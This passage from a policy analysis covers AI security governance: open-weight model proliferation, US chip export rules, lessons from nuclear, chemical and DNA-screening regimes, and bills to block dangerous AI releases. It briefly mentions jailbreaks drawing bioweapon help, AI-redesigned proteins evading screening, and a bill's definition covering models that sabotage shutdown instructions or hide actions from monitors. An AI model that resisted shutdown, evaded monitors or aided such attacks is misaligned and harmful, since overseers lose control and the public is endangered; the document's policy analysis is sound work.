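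The developer cannot repair such a copy. It can publish a safer version, but users don't have to switch, and those with bad intentions would keep the old one. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the model, so most people who pass it on break no agreement. A government could order download sites in its own country to remove the files, but copies would remain on private machines and on sites elsewhere.

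A ban on using Chinese models would be hard to enforce in the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that such models are already common across the American economy and that much of their use is hard to track. Businesses choose them because they are cheap and easy to adapt. In AISI's tests, an attempt at a simulated network attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far. Attackers can also compare models on price and capability, and CrowdStrike, a security company, reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

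### Limiting Chinese developers' computing power

The United States can still make the next Chinese model harder to train. It has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies found they could rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed the ranking of the world's largest importers of these chips as new data centres there served customers in China.

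A BIS rule has restricted this practice since 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the data centre will give Chinese companies more than a certain amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The limit also covers companies based elsewhere with a Chinese parent, and companies from other restricted countries such as Russia and Iran.

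That limit matters for training because 750 H100 chips would take more than two years to carry out 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly what the largest Chinese training runs have used. This rough estimate assumes that each chip achieves 40% of its peak of about 10^15 operations per second, as large training runs often do. A developer could not easily get around the limit by using several smaller sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work.

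The rule depends on suppliers knowing who uses their chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter must obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses to give enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. Chips already abroad can also need a new authorisation if the data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the limit. Operators already above it have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

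WilmerHale points out that the rule departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing, so the agency may have to defend it in court. BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited renting such chips to Chinese companies.

It is too early to measure the rule's effect on Chinese developers. Data centre operators still have time to apply for licences, and BIS will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so some Chinese companies may keep their access.

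The rule does not affect models that are already public, which need far less hardware to run than to train. GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters take up about 320 gigabytes if each is stored in one byte, so the model fits on a single server with eight H100 chips. Better training methods could also reduce the computing power needed to train the next model.

### Whether a few months' delay is worth the cost

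The critics argue that a domestic control is pointless if an equally capable model is freely available abroad. The case of Mythos Preview seems to support them. Anthropic withheld the model from attackers and most defenders, and within five months GLM-5.3 gave both groups nearly the same ability to write browser exploits.

The reply is that defenders can do a lot in five months. Partners with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by June. If developers fixed those flaws before late August, GLM-5.3 could no longer find them in up-to-date software. Each time a developer initially restricts a new closed model, defenders could get another head start, as long as closed models stay ahead of open ones.

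How much a head start helps depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Anthropic notes that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. Open models make such flaws easier to exploit. Kumari describes a test in which GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, combined two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. A head start therefore does much more to protect a browser that updates itself overnight than hospital equipment that nobody has updated for years.

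The critics also assume that foreign developers will catch up just as fast whatever American companies do. The House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, partly through distillation. If the committee is right, withholding a model from the public also withholds it from imitators, and the gap grows. The committee has a political interest in that conclusion, and it is hard to separate copied skill from original work. But the recent decisions by Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba also suggest that an equally dangerous model will not always be freely available.

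A delay of a few months helps less against biological weapons, because defenders have nothing as quick as a software update. A new vaccine or a better detection system usually takes much longer to develop than open models take to match closed ones. A control that only delays access to knowledge about biological weapons would need to delay it by years.

On balance, restricting a model with new hacking skills is reasonable if defenders get access at once and the restriction is short. The case for the restriction weakens with each month it continues after a comparable open model appears, because by then it mostly affects people who obey the rules.

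Better evidence could settle much of this dispute, starting with a measurement of the gap between open and closed models. Evaluators could measure it by giving each new open model the tests that closed models have already passed. A good test would be Zero Energy, the hardened network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in November. If an open model passes it by March 2027, the gap is about four months. If none has passed by the end of 2027, the gap has grown to more than a year.

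For the flaws that Mythos Preview's early users reported, researchers could also measure what share of affected machines had the fix when GLM-5.3 came out. A share of 90% would strongly support the case for delay, while 20% would suggest that defenders had not used most of the head start. Finally, investigators could record which models attackers use. If nearly all serious AI-assisted attacks involve open models, tighter rules for hosted models will prevent few of them, unless attackers chose open models because hosted providers had blocked them. CrowdStrike's report on DeepSeek helps with this question, but a count of victims cannot show whether the hackers would have succeeded without AI.

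## Security rules for nuclear sites, chemical plants and DNA synthesis

Governments required private companies to guard dangerous materials long before AI. American nuclear plants must be able to fight off an armed attack, and from 2007 to 2023 high-risk chemical sites had to follow government-approved security plans. Companies that make DNA to order mostly screen their customers voluntarily. The nuclear and chemical rules have a long enough record to show their weaknesses, but the AI laws of 2025 and 2026 are still too new.

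The broadest comparison comes from RAND, a US research organisation. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied American security regimes in several industries, reviewed the literature and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They count seven regimes, although their overview has eight entries:

| Rules | What they protect | Who runs them |
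|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act and reactor rules | Nuclear power plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (lapsed in 2023) | Dangerous chemicals | CISA |
| Critical Infrastructure Protection standards | The electricity grid | An industry body and a federal regulator |
| National Industrial Security Program | Classified information held by contractors | Defense Department |
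| Defence contract clause on cybersecurity | Other sensitive defence information | Defense Department |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services for federal agencies | General Services Administration |
| HIPAA | Patients' health records | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Payment card standard (PCI DSS) | Card data | Industry council |

The study is mainly about protecting AI models from thieves and saboteurs, so it has little bearing on a paying customer who gets a chatbot to help with an attack. RAND also could not determine which regime produces the best security, because there is little public data on how well the regulated companies resist attacks. The study's lessons are mostly about getting companies to follow rules.

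### What makes companies comply

RAND identifies four things a regime needs: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and consequences for failure. Regimes that were weak in one of these had more gaps in security.

The electricity grid shows why legal authority matters. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people, the industry set up a body to promote voluntary reliability standards. Some companies did not fully follow them, and Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. The White House accord on AI resembles the grid's voluntary period because it has shared promises but no penalties. AI companies may have even less reason to keep such promises. A power company that neglects its equipment can black out its own customers, whereas a developer may lose very little when someone uses its model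 to attack a hospital.

A regulator with authority also needs staff. HIPAA covers more than a million healthcare providers, insurers and related organisations, but the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60. AI regulators have few frontier developers to oversee, so even the 36-person EU unit could get to know each of them. But they have to keep up with faster change, because a frontier developer may release a model with new abilities every few months, while a hospital's duty to encrypt its records changes little from year to year.

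The evidence against relying on companies to assess themselves is strong. The Defense Department used to let contractors attest that they met its cybersecurity rules. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors without multifactor authentication, a basic protection against stolen passwords. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win contracts. Health officials also found widespread failures once they started auditing providers proactively.

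This lesson applies well to AI developers' ordinary security measures, which an auditor can check in much the same way. It applies less well to dangerous capabilities, because experts still disagree about which tests show that a model could help build a biological weapon. Outside checks can fail even when the test is straightforward. Some of the scanning tools used to certify payment card security missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

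RAND finds no single best way to write the requirements. Detailed rules are easier to understand and enforce, but companies may treat them as a checklist. Rules that set only an outcome let each site choose measures that suit it. A university that stores dangerous chemicals in one building, for example, is better off with strong locks there than with a fence around the campus. But somebody has to judge whether each company's solution is good enough, and small companies may lack the staff to design one.

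Outcome-based rules suit AI better because the right safeguards change quickly, but the rules still need updating. The chemical programme set outcomes, yet the government did not update the programme's cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade.

Regulators in RAND's cases usually gave a company time to fix a problem and kept fines or the loss of a licence for serious or repeated failures. That is sensible when an inspector finds a hole in a fence before an intruder does, but it doesn't help much after someone has stolen a model's weights. A regulator of AI security would therefore have to be stricter about weaknesses that have not yet caused any harm.

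### Nuclear plants and the defined threat

A company cannot run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). To keep the licence, it must be able to defend the plant against the "design basis threat", a description of possible attackers that the NRC bases on the tactics of real terrorist groups. The details are secret, but the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control* describes the attackers in general terms as a well-trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives. After Congress told the NRC to reconsider the threat, the NRC revised it in 2007 to include attackers who split into several teams and enter from different sides, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

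The NRC tests the defences with mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises. It began them in 1991 and at first visited each plant about once every eight years, but since the attacks of 11 September 2001 it has visited every three years. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* explains that inspectors study the plant's security plan, earlier reports and tabletop drills to find possible weak points, then design a commando-style attack around them. The plant gets advance notice so that one set of guards can take part while another protects the site. The mock attackers try to reach and "destroy" key equipment. Military advisers from US Special Operations Command help judge both sides.

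If the exercise reveals a potentially significant weakness, the operator has to deal with it promptly. The NRC can also fine an operator, publish its violations, or modify, suspend or revoke its licence. A power company that loses its licence can no longer earn any income from the plant.

Before 2001, nuclear plant operators supplied the mock attackers, often including the plants' own security guards. The quality of the attackers varied, and the guards had a conflict of interest. The NRC later required a team trained to NRC standards and a clear separation between attackers and defenders.

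The NRC is now giving some of this control back to the operators. On 3 April 2026 its commissioners voted to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that operators will then run them while the NRC observes. The annualised inspection time for the exercises will fall from 287 hours to between 149 and 170. The NRC will also stop labelling the results "effective" or "ineffective".

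Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that operators know their plants best and can make the scenarios more realistic. He also expects both sides to learn more once they stop worrying about who won. The NRC will still choose the target, and its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) states that the agency keeps the power to review and approve the scenarios. These protections are real, but an operator that helps plan the mock attack on its own plant has a reason to avoid the weak spots it knows about. Without a pass-or-fail result, it will also be harder to tell whether a plant's security is getting worse.

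In June the NRC (2026) proposed replacing many of its detailed security requirements with outcome-based ones. It estimates that this would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with nearly all of the savings going to the industry. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that the existing rules reflect past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) counters that the proposal would let owners dramatically weaken their defences and is simply meant to save them money. Regulators have to keep justifying the cost of security rules even when the rules guard against a nuclear disaster, especially when none has happened for a long time.

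A defined threat would work well for AI developers. A regulator could name the attackers they must keep out, such as the intelligence service of a large state, so that no developer would gain an advantage by preparing for a weaker attacker. The EU's code of practice largely leaves this choice to each company. Mock attacks would also work for AI developers. Mitch and colleagues note that some US government hacking teams use classified intelligence to imitate foreign spies, and that one CISA team spent eight months testing a single federal agency. Commercial tests usually last two or three months.

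The comparison fails once an attack has succeeded. Damage from sabotage at a nuclear plant starts in one place, while a stolen copy of a model's weights can cause harm anywhere. Saboteurs also have to travel to the plant and get past armed guards, whereas a thief can copy the weights over a network from another country. The developer may not notice the theft, because the original is left untouched.

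The nuclear threat also changes slowly enough for officials to update their definition of it every few years. In AI, each new model may improve both the attackers' tools and the models they want to steal. Given how far models advanced in AISI's cyber tests during 2026, a definition of the threat written in March would have been badly out of date by late December.

An AI developer has to guard against its customers as well as intruders, because customers use the dangerous technology itself, whereas a nuclear power plant's customers only receive electricity.

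### The chemical programme and its end

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards were designed for a much larger and more varied industry. The United States had about 45,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals in 2023, from large refineries to university laboratories. A facility had to report to CISA if it held more than a set amount of certain chemicals. CISA then judged the risk, mainly from the chemicals' quantity and concentration, and classed about 3,200 facilities as high-risk. Only these had to write a security plan.

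High-risk facilities were sorted into tiers and had to meet 18 standards, including ones for fences, access, cybersecurity and background checks. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) explains that CISA did not prescribe particular measures. Each facility wrote its own plan, which CISA had to approve. The EU's code of practice for AI requires no such approval.

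Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years to check whether each facility was following its plan, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026). They found intrusion alarms that nobody was monitoring, poorly controlled chemicals and missing background checks. CISA could order facilities that did not comply to fix the problem. The programme also checked about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot search themselves. This cost about $500,000 a year.

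The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but opponents in the Senate blocked the bill two days before the deadline. Senator Rand Paul argued that the programme burdened businesses, kept new ones out of the market and duplicated other rules. The last point had some support, as GAO had found in 2021 that six of the eight other federal programmes it reviewed had requirements that overlapped with the chemical standards for certain facilities. GAO had also found gaps, because the law exempted some facilities from the standards.

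A voluntary programme called ChemLock has partly replaced the old mandatory one. It offers free security assessments, training and exercises, but facilities can ignore the advice. CISA can no longer demand a security plan, inspect a site without its consent or order a fix. It also has no way to find out which facilities are high-risk. The voluntary help has shrunk too, as the number of active CISA staff supporting chemical security fell from 214 in the 2024 financial year to 52 a year later, and the agency cut back on site visits.

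Nobody knows how much security has declined. CISA has not studied the effects of the lapse, and GAO could not review the old inspection data because CISA no longer keeps it in a readily accessible form. Many facilities probably kept the fences and cameras they had already paid for, but they have less reason to keep paying someone to monitor the cameras. Both CISA and the industry representatives GAO interviewed named the loss of watchlist checks as the biggest problem. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement in September 2026, but the Department of Homeland Security disagreed.

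The lapse shows the risk of putting expiry dates in AI laws. They let a small group of opponents end a programme that nearly everyone else supports. Expiry dates are attractive in a fast-changing field because they force lawmakers to remove outdated rules, but Congress could instead require a regular review and leave the old rules in force until it votes to change them.

Concentrating on the riskiest sites suits AI, and a regulator could review a plan from every frontier developer more easily than from 3,200 chemical facilities. Deciding which developers are risky is much harder. A weight limit for chlorine stays useful because a tonne is as poisonous this year as last year, whereas a limit based on training compute becomes outdated as training methods improve. An inspector can also find that a barrel is missing by counting, but counting the known copies of a model's weights would not reveal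 a copy on a thief's computer.

### DNA synthesis screening

DNA synthesis companies make DNA to match a sequence the customer sends. Laboratories use it to develop vaccines, improve crops and do basic research. A customer could also order part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin, so many companies compare orders with databases of worrying sequences and check who is buying. If an order raises concern, a specialist reviews it and the company can refuse it.

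RAND's comparison did not include DNA synthesis screening, which has been voluntary for most of its history. Several of the largest synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure. But screening takes time and money, and a customer refused by one company can try another that does not screen.

The US government tried to use its research budget to change this. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy synthetic DNA only from companies that followed its screening rules. The companies would attest to their own compliance, an approach that had already worked badly for defence contractors. The framework also did not cover buyers who used private money.

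In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework for screening DNA synthesis orders within 90 days. The order called for screening that the government could verify, with penalties including the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years. The deadline passed in August 2025 without a new framework, leaving laboratories unsure which rules applied.

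Other proposals would apply directly to DNA sellers. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and Council must approve. In the United States, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would have the Commerce Department write mandatory rules. Britain chose voluntary guidance in October 2024.

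AI is making screening harder. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published a study in *Science* that tested whether AI could disguise dangerous proteins from screening software. They used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, into more than 70,000 variants. Some of the programs missed many of them. After updates, the programs caught an average of about 97% of the variants most likely to still work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so the study does not show how many would have been harmful. It does show that a law requiring a particular screening program could become outdated even if everyone obeyed it.

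DNA screening is the older control most like the safeguards on a hosted chatbot. In both cases, the company sees every request, can refuse it and can improve its filter for all customers at once. The redesigned proteins got past screening much as a jailbreak gets past a chatbot's safeguards, and the updates fixed most of the problem. Machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory are more like open-weight models, because no seller checks each request.

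The main difference is that a DNA company delivers a physical product. If it wrongly approves an order, one customer gets one package, whereas anyone can copy a dangerous model once a developer publishes it. Because the product is physical, compulsory DNA screening would also be a valuable backup to controls on AI. Someone who got a virus design from a downloaded Chinese model would still need the genetic material, and a DNA company could refuse to make it. Cyberattacks have no comparable bottleneck, because an attacker can use malicious code as soon as the model has written it.

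### RAND's options for AI

Mitch and colleagues propose four ways to improve security at AI developers:

| Option | Who is covered | Consequence of failure | Expected security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards set by law | All developers of high-risk models | Fines, suspended training or release, bad publicity | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal customers | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
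| Industry certification | Developers that join | Loss of certificate, bad publicity | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | None | Low |

The ratings are RAND's judgements. The options that provide the most security also put the heaviest burden on companies. RAND does not say which option is best, but it suggests that strict government standards may be justified if AI could cause a catastrophe.

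Under the strictest option, Congress would turn the government's AI testing centre into a regulator. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to protect them against state hackers, undergo government break-in tests and report serious security incidents within 72 hours. Developers of models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations would have to follow basic rules and be audited yearly. Developers of smaller models would have to register them and certify their own compliance.

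The suggested fines are larger than those in the state laws. The fine for a critical failure would start at $10 million and rise by perhaps $5 million for each further day the failure continued, up to a cap of around 2% of annual revenue. A developer with $5 billion in revenue would reach its cap of $100 million after 18 more days.

The tiers would be harder to justify. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens needs about 10^23 operations, so many fairly small developers would face yearly audits. The 400-billion-parameter model from the European example would fall into the same middle tier and would not have to be secured against state hackers. RAND presents the thresholds as illustrations, and a regulator could combine them with capability tests.

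The federal authorisation scheme would be quicker to create because it could build on existing purchasing rules. It would probably influence companies that already sell to the government, but a developer could avoid it by giving up those sales. Industry certification would draw on the best technical knowledge, but the companies would have a reason to keep the standard low enough to pass. Government help with testing and staff vetting would be useful under any of the four options, but it would require more people, since CISA's hacking team also lost staff in 2025.

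RAND's strictest option would let the regulator halt training or release until a developer had fixed critical security problems. The regulator could use this power only if the developer had failed to protect its model, so it could not stop a developer with excellent security from releasing a dangerous model.

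## Proposals for a legal power to stop a dangerous release

No US statute lets officials block or withdraw an AI model because of what it can do. The Commerce Department had to use export control law against Fable 5 in June 2026, whereas the European Commission can already recall a model under the AI Act. Closing this gap would require a standing legal power, with triggers that developers know in advance and court review of how officials use it.

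Five days after the June order, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that Washington had shown it could stop a frontier model but still had no clear answer on who should decide, what evidence should justify the decision, or how the public would know the decision was right. Congress has not settled these questions, and Just Security notes that bills on frontier AI have repeatedly stalled in committee.

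### The order Trump called off in May

In early May the White House was considering a much stronger measure than the voluntary scheme it later adopted. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on 6 May that companies might have to hold back new models until they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company to prove that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so a similar rule for AI would put the burden of proof on the developer. The tests would be harder to design than drug trials, which measure what happens to patients who take a medicine as directed, because AI testers would have to anticipate how people might deliberately misuse the model.

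CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* reports that the technology industry and other parts of the White House objected to the licensing idea. It was gone by the time a draft leaked. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that most of the draft dealt with the government's own cyber defences. Developers could choose to give officials up to 90 days' access to a new model, and a clause ruled out mandatory licensing. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR.

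Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks had phoned the president that morning, reportedly to pass on fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing and give China the lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump in the hours before the decision. There were also practical doubts, including why the Treasury would lead the work on software flaws and whether a developer could still share its model with allied governments during the review.

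Trump's supporters were divided. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in the president's movement had urged him to make testing mandatory. On 2 June Trump signed nearly the same text, with the review cut to 30 days. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps won the fight over the delay but lost the larger dispute.

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on 26 May that without an orderly process the government would improvise in the next crisis, which they called "a recipe for overreach". Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic 17 days later. If a few phone calls can delay a voluntary scheme, as happened in May, similar calls could persuade an agency not to block a release, unless a statute requires the agency to act or at least to explain why it did not.

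### Who could stop a model, and when

On 10 June, two days before the government used export law against his company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal power to block dangerous models. Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework. Index.vn reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed tying federal contracts to security reviews.

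Three bills in Congress go further than any existing US law. Two are House bills, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Sanders and Casar summarise the third in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Procedure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Missing or poor evaluation, or an evaluation that finds a significant risk of catastrophe | A government agency, possibly only through a court | Fast-track court review | Fines that rise with worldwide revenue, and a ban on further releases |
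| ARI's plan | A model has not passed a federal review | The government's testing centre at first, then a new Commerce office | Review before release | Loss of federal contracts |
| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary | 45-day order, hearing, then renewable 90-day orders | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful breaches |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident that has already happened | Homeland security secretary | Appeal to the secretary within 48 hours, or to a court within 60 days | Up to $20 million a day |
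| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any superintelligence, or an advanced model without approval | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Approval before release | "Corporate death penalty", and up to 20 years in prison |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. Under the text introduced in July, the commerce secretary could restrict a model's development, release or internal use. Before issuing a provisional order, the secretary would have to hear the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. A longer order would need a written finding that set out the facts, and each renewal would need a new finding. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days.

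The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, but it adds help with a "cyber weapon", so it could cover a case where a gang directs a model through each step of an attack. The state definitions probably do not cover that case. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. The secretary could therefore argue that a risk was already present, and so imminent, without showing that anyone was planning an attack.

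This would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent some repeats of the June letter. But Commerce could still give a different reason, such as the danger that a foreign intelligence service would obtain the model.

The FRONTIER Act would require outside assessment of the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that each would have to hire a licensed private verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary. Verifiers would usually judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a very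 useful model could pass with a higher risk than a less useful one.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical means to shut down their models, but the government could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident". These incidents include behaviour the developer did not intend that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, and cases where a model sabotages an instruction to shut down or hides its actions from a monitor. A model that could help design a biological weapon but had not yet done any harm would not qualify. The definition also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so OpenAI could have argued that the intrusion at Hugging Face did not count. The bill covers models that customers use through a hosted service or something similar, so it would probably not apply to a company that only published weights.

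Part of the dispute is which department should hold the power. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen, 2026) links to an argument, made in support of the FRONTIER Act, that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". A separate kill-switch bill from Senator John Kennedy, which the Senate blocked in September, would have left the switch under private control.

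Sanders and Casar propose a ban on artificial superintelligence rather than an emergency power. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that their bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new department writes safety rules, and then require federal approval before release. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports Casar's statement that the bill would immediately halt dangerous abilities such as developing biochemical weapons. The department would supervise the removal of abilities such as unauthorised cyberattacks, although hacking skill is hard to separate from programming skill.

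The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that AI already in use has the traits the sponsors want to ban. The sponsors' early summary was broad, covering any system that matched human performance in "a broad range of domains or tasks" or could easily be modified to do so. Their description when they introduced the bill was narrower, referring to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Current models might still meet that test on some readings, and a developer facing 20 years in prison would want a clearer definition.

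ARI's plan would be the easiest to start, because the government can change its purchasing rules without waiting for Congress. The plan would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing for frontier training or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. But until Congress created the enforcement office ARI also wants, a developer willing to give up federal customers could release a model that had failed its review.

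An older bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would also make testing compulsory. The Energy Department would run an evaluation programme, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to a Senate committee the same day.

### One release under two proposals

Suppose a developer large enough to be covered by both Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act releases a new model. An independent evaluator has tested it for a month and concluded that its safeguards keep the risk of a biological attack low. A week later, scientists at a government laboratory find a jailbreak that gets the model to provide expert help with a dangerous virus, beyond what is available in public sources. The developer promises a fix in three weeks but refuses to withdraw the model in the meantime.

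Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order immediately if he decided the danger left no time for a hearing. He could suspend the model entirely, or restrict only its answers on biology or its use by people the developer had not vetted. A developer that ignored the order for three weeks would risk $210 million in civil penalties, and its executives could face prosecution.

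Under Anthropic's framework, the agency might have to leave the model on the market, because one of the suggested safeguards would bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act only if the developer had failed to publish the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified, biased, or had too little time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment had found a significant risk. None of these applies here. The government scientists could show the evaluator their jailbreak, but the agency would have to wait for the evaluator to change its conclusion.

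If the evaluator had instead been given only two days with the model and nobody had found a jailbreak, Anthropic's framework would let the agency seek a fine and a ban on the developer's next models until someone had done a proper evaluation. The commerce secretary would have no evidence of an imminent catastrophe and so could not issue an emergency order, but the developer could face ordinary fines if it had denied its verifier access.

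Anthropic presents its safeguards as options, so a legislature could drop the limit on the agency's own judgement. There is a good case for dropping it for biological weapons, because a mistaken three-week suspension would do much less harm than an epidemic. But the June order was based on the government's own disputed view of the risk, which is a reason to keep some limit.

The FRONTIER Act would give a developer more protection than Anthropic had in June, but less than its many deadlines suggest. The developer would see the information behind the order, and the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. But if the developer asked for the hearing on day 10 and the secretary took the full 30 days to decide, the decision would come on day 40. The June order lasted 18 days. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review the order until the secretary made it final. If he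 let it lapse on day 45 instead, no court would ever rule on whether the evidence had supported it.

### Britain's promise to legislate

Britain's AISI is one of the most capable government testers, but it cannot compel a developer to submit a model or delay its release. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that a major cyberattack on the country was "likely, if not inevitable". He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The government pledged to look at stronger legal protections and to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. It also plans to build on two pilot schemes that used frontier models to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems.

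The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords at the time, is the nearest opportunity to legislate. Ministers were looking at how it might help identify serious AI incidents and near misses. The bill's main reporting duty falls on the organisation under attack, and this could fill part of the gap that leaves. But better reporting would not give AISI a right to examine a model before its public release. Narayan's promise also does not specify what would make a law necessary.

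A legal right to test models would probably be more useful to Britain than a right to block them. A ban would stop British hospitals and banks from using a model while attackers abroad continued to use it. A right to test would let AISI examine any model sold in the country, even if the developer did not want to cooperate, and warn hospitals and banks about it.

### Licensing bodies and private verifiers

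Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks an FDA for AI would be a mistake. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that the risks of such a general technology are too varied for one licensing body. He also expects both the AI industry and its opponents to put political pressure on such a body. His argument about variety is weaker for a body that deals only with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but the events of May support his worry about pressure.

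Ball does support some oversight of developers: national transparency rules, more money for government testing, and a network of private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that would check companies' safety claims. The Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball is a senior fellow, published a defence of the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds. The defence traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of meeting them.

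Competition could also reward leniency, because a developer that chooses its own verifier has a reason to choose an easy one. To discourage this, the FRONTIER Act would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be careful. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. That would address the problem more directly, because those developers would not choose their own evaluators. Private verification can support a power to block releases but can't replace it, because someone would still need the power to act on a bad report.

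### Capture, free speech and delay

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The framework's thresholds partly answer that charge, because a start-up would have no obligations until it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. But a fast-growing challenger would still face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor.

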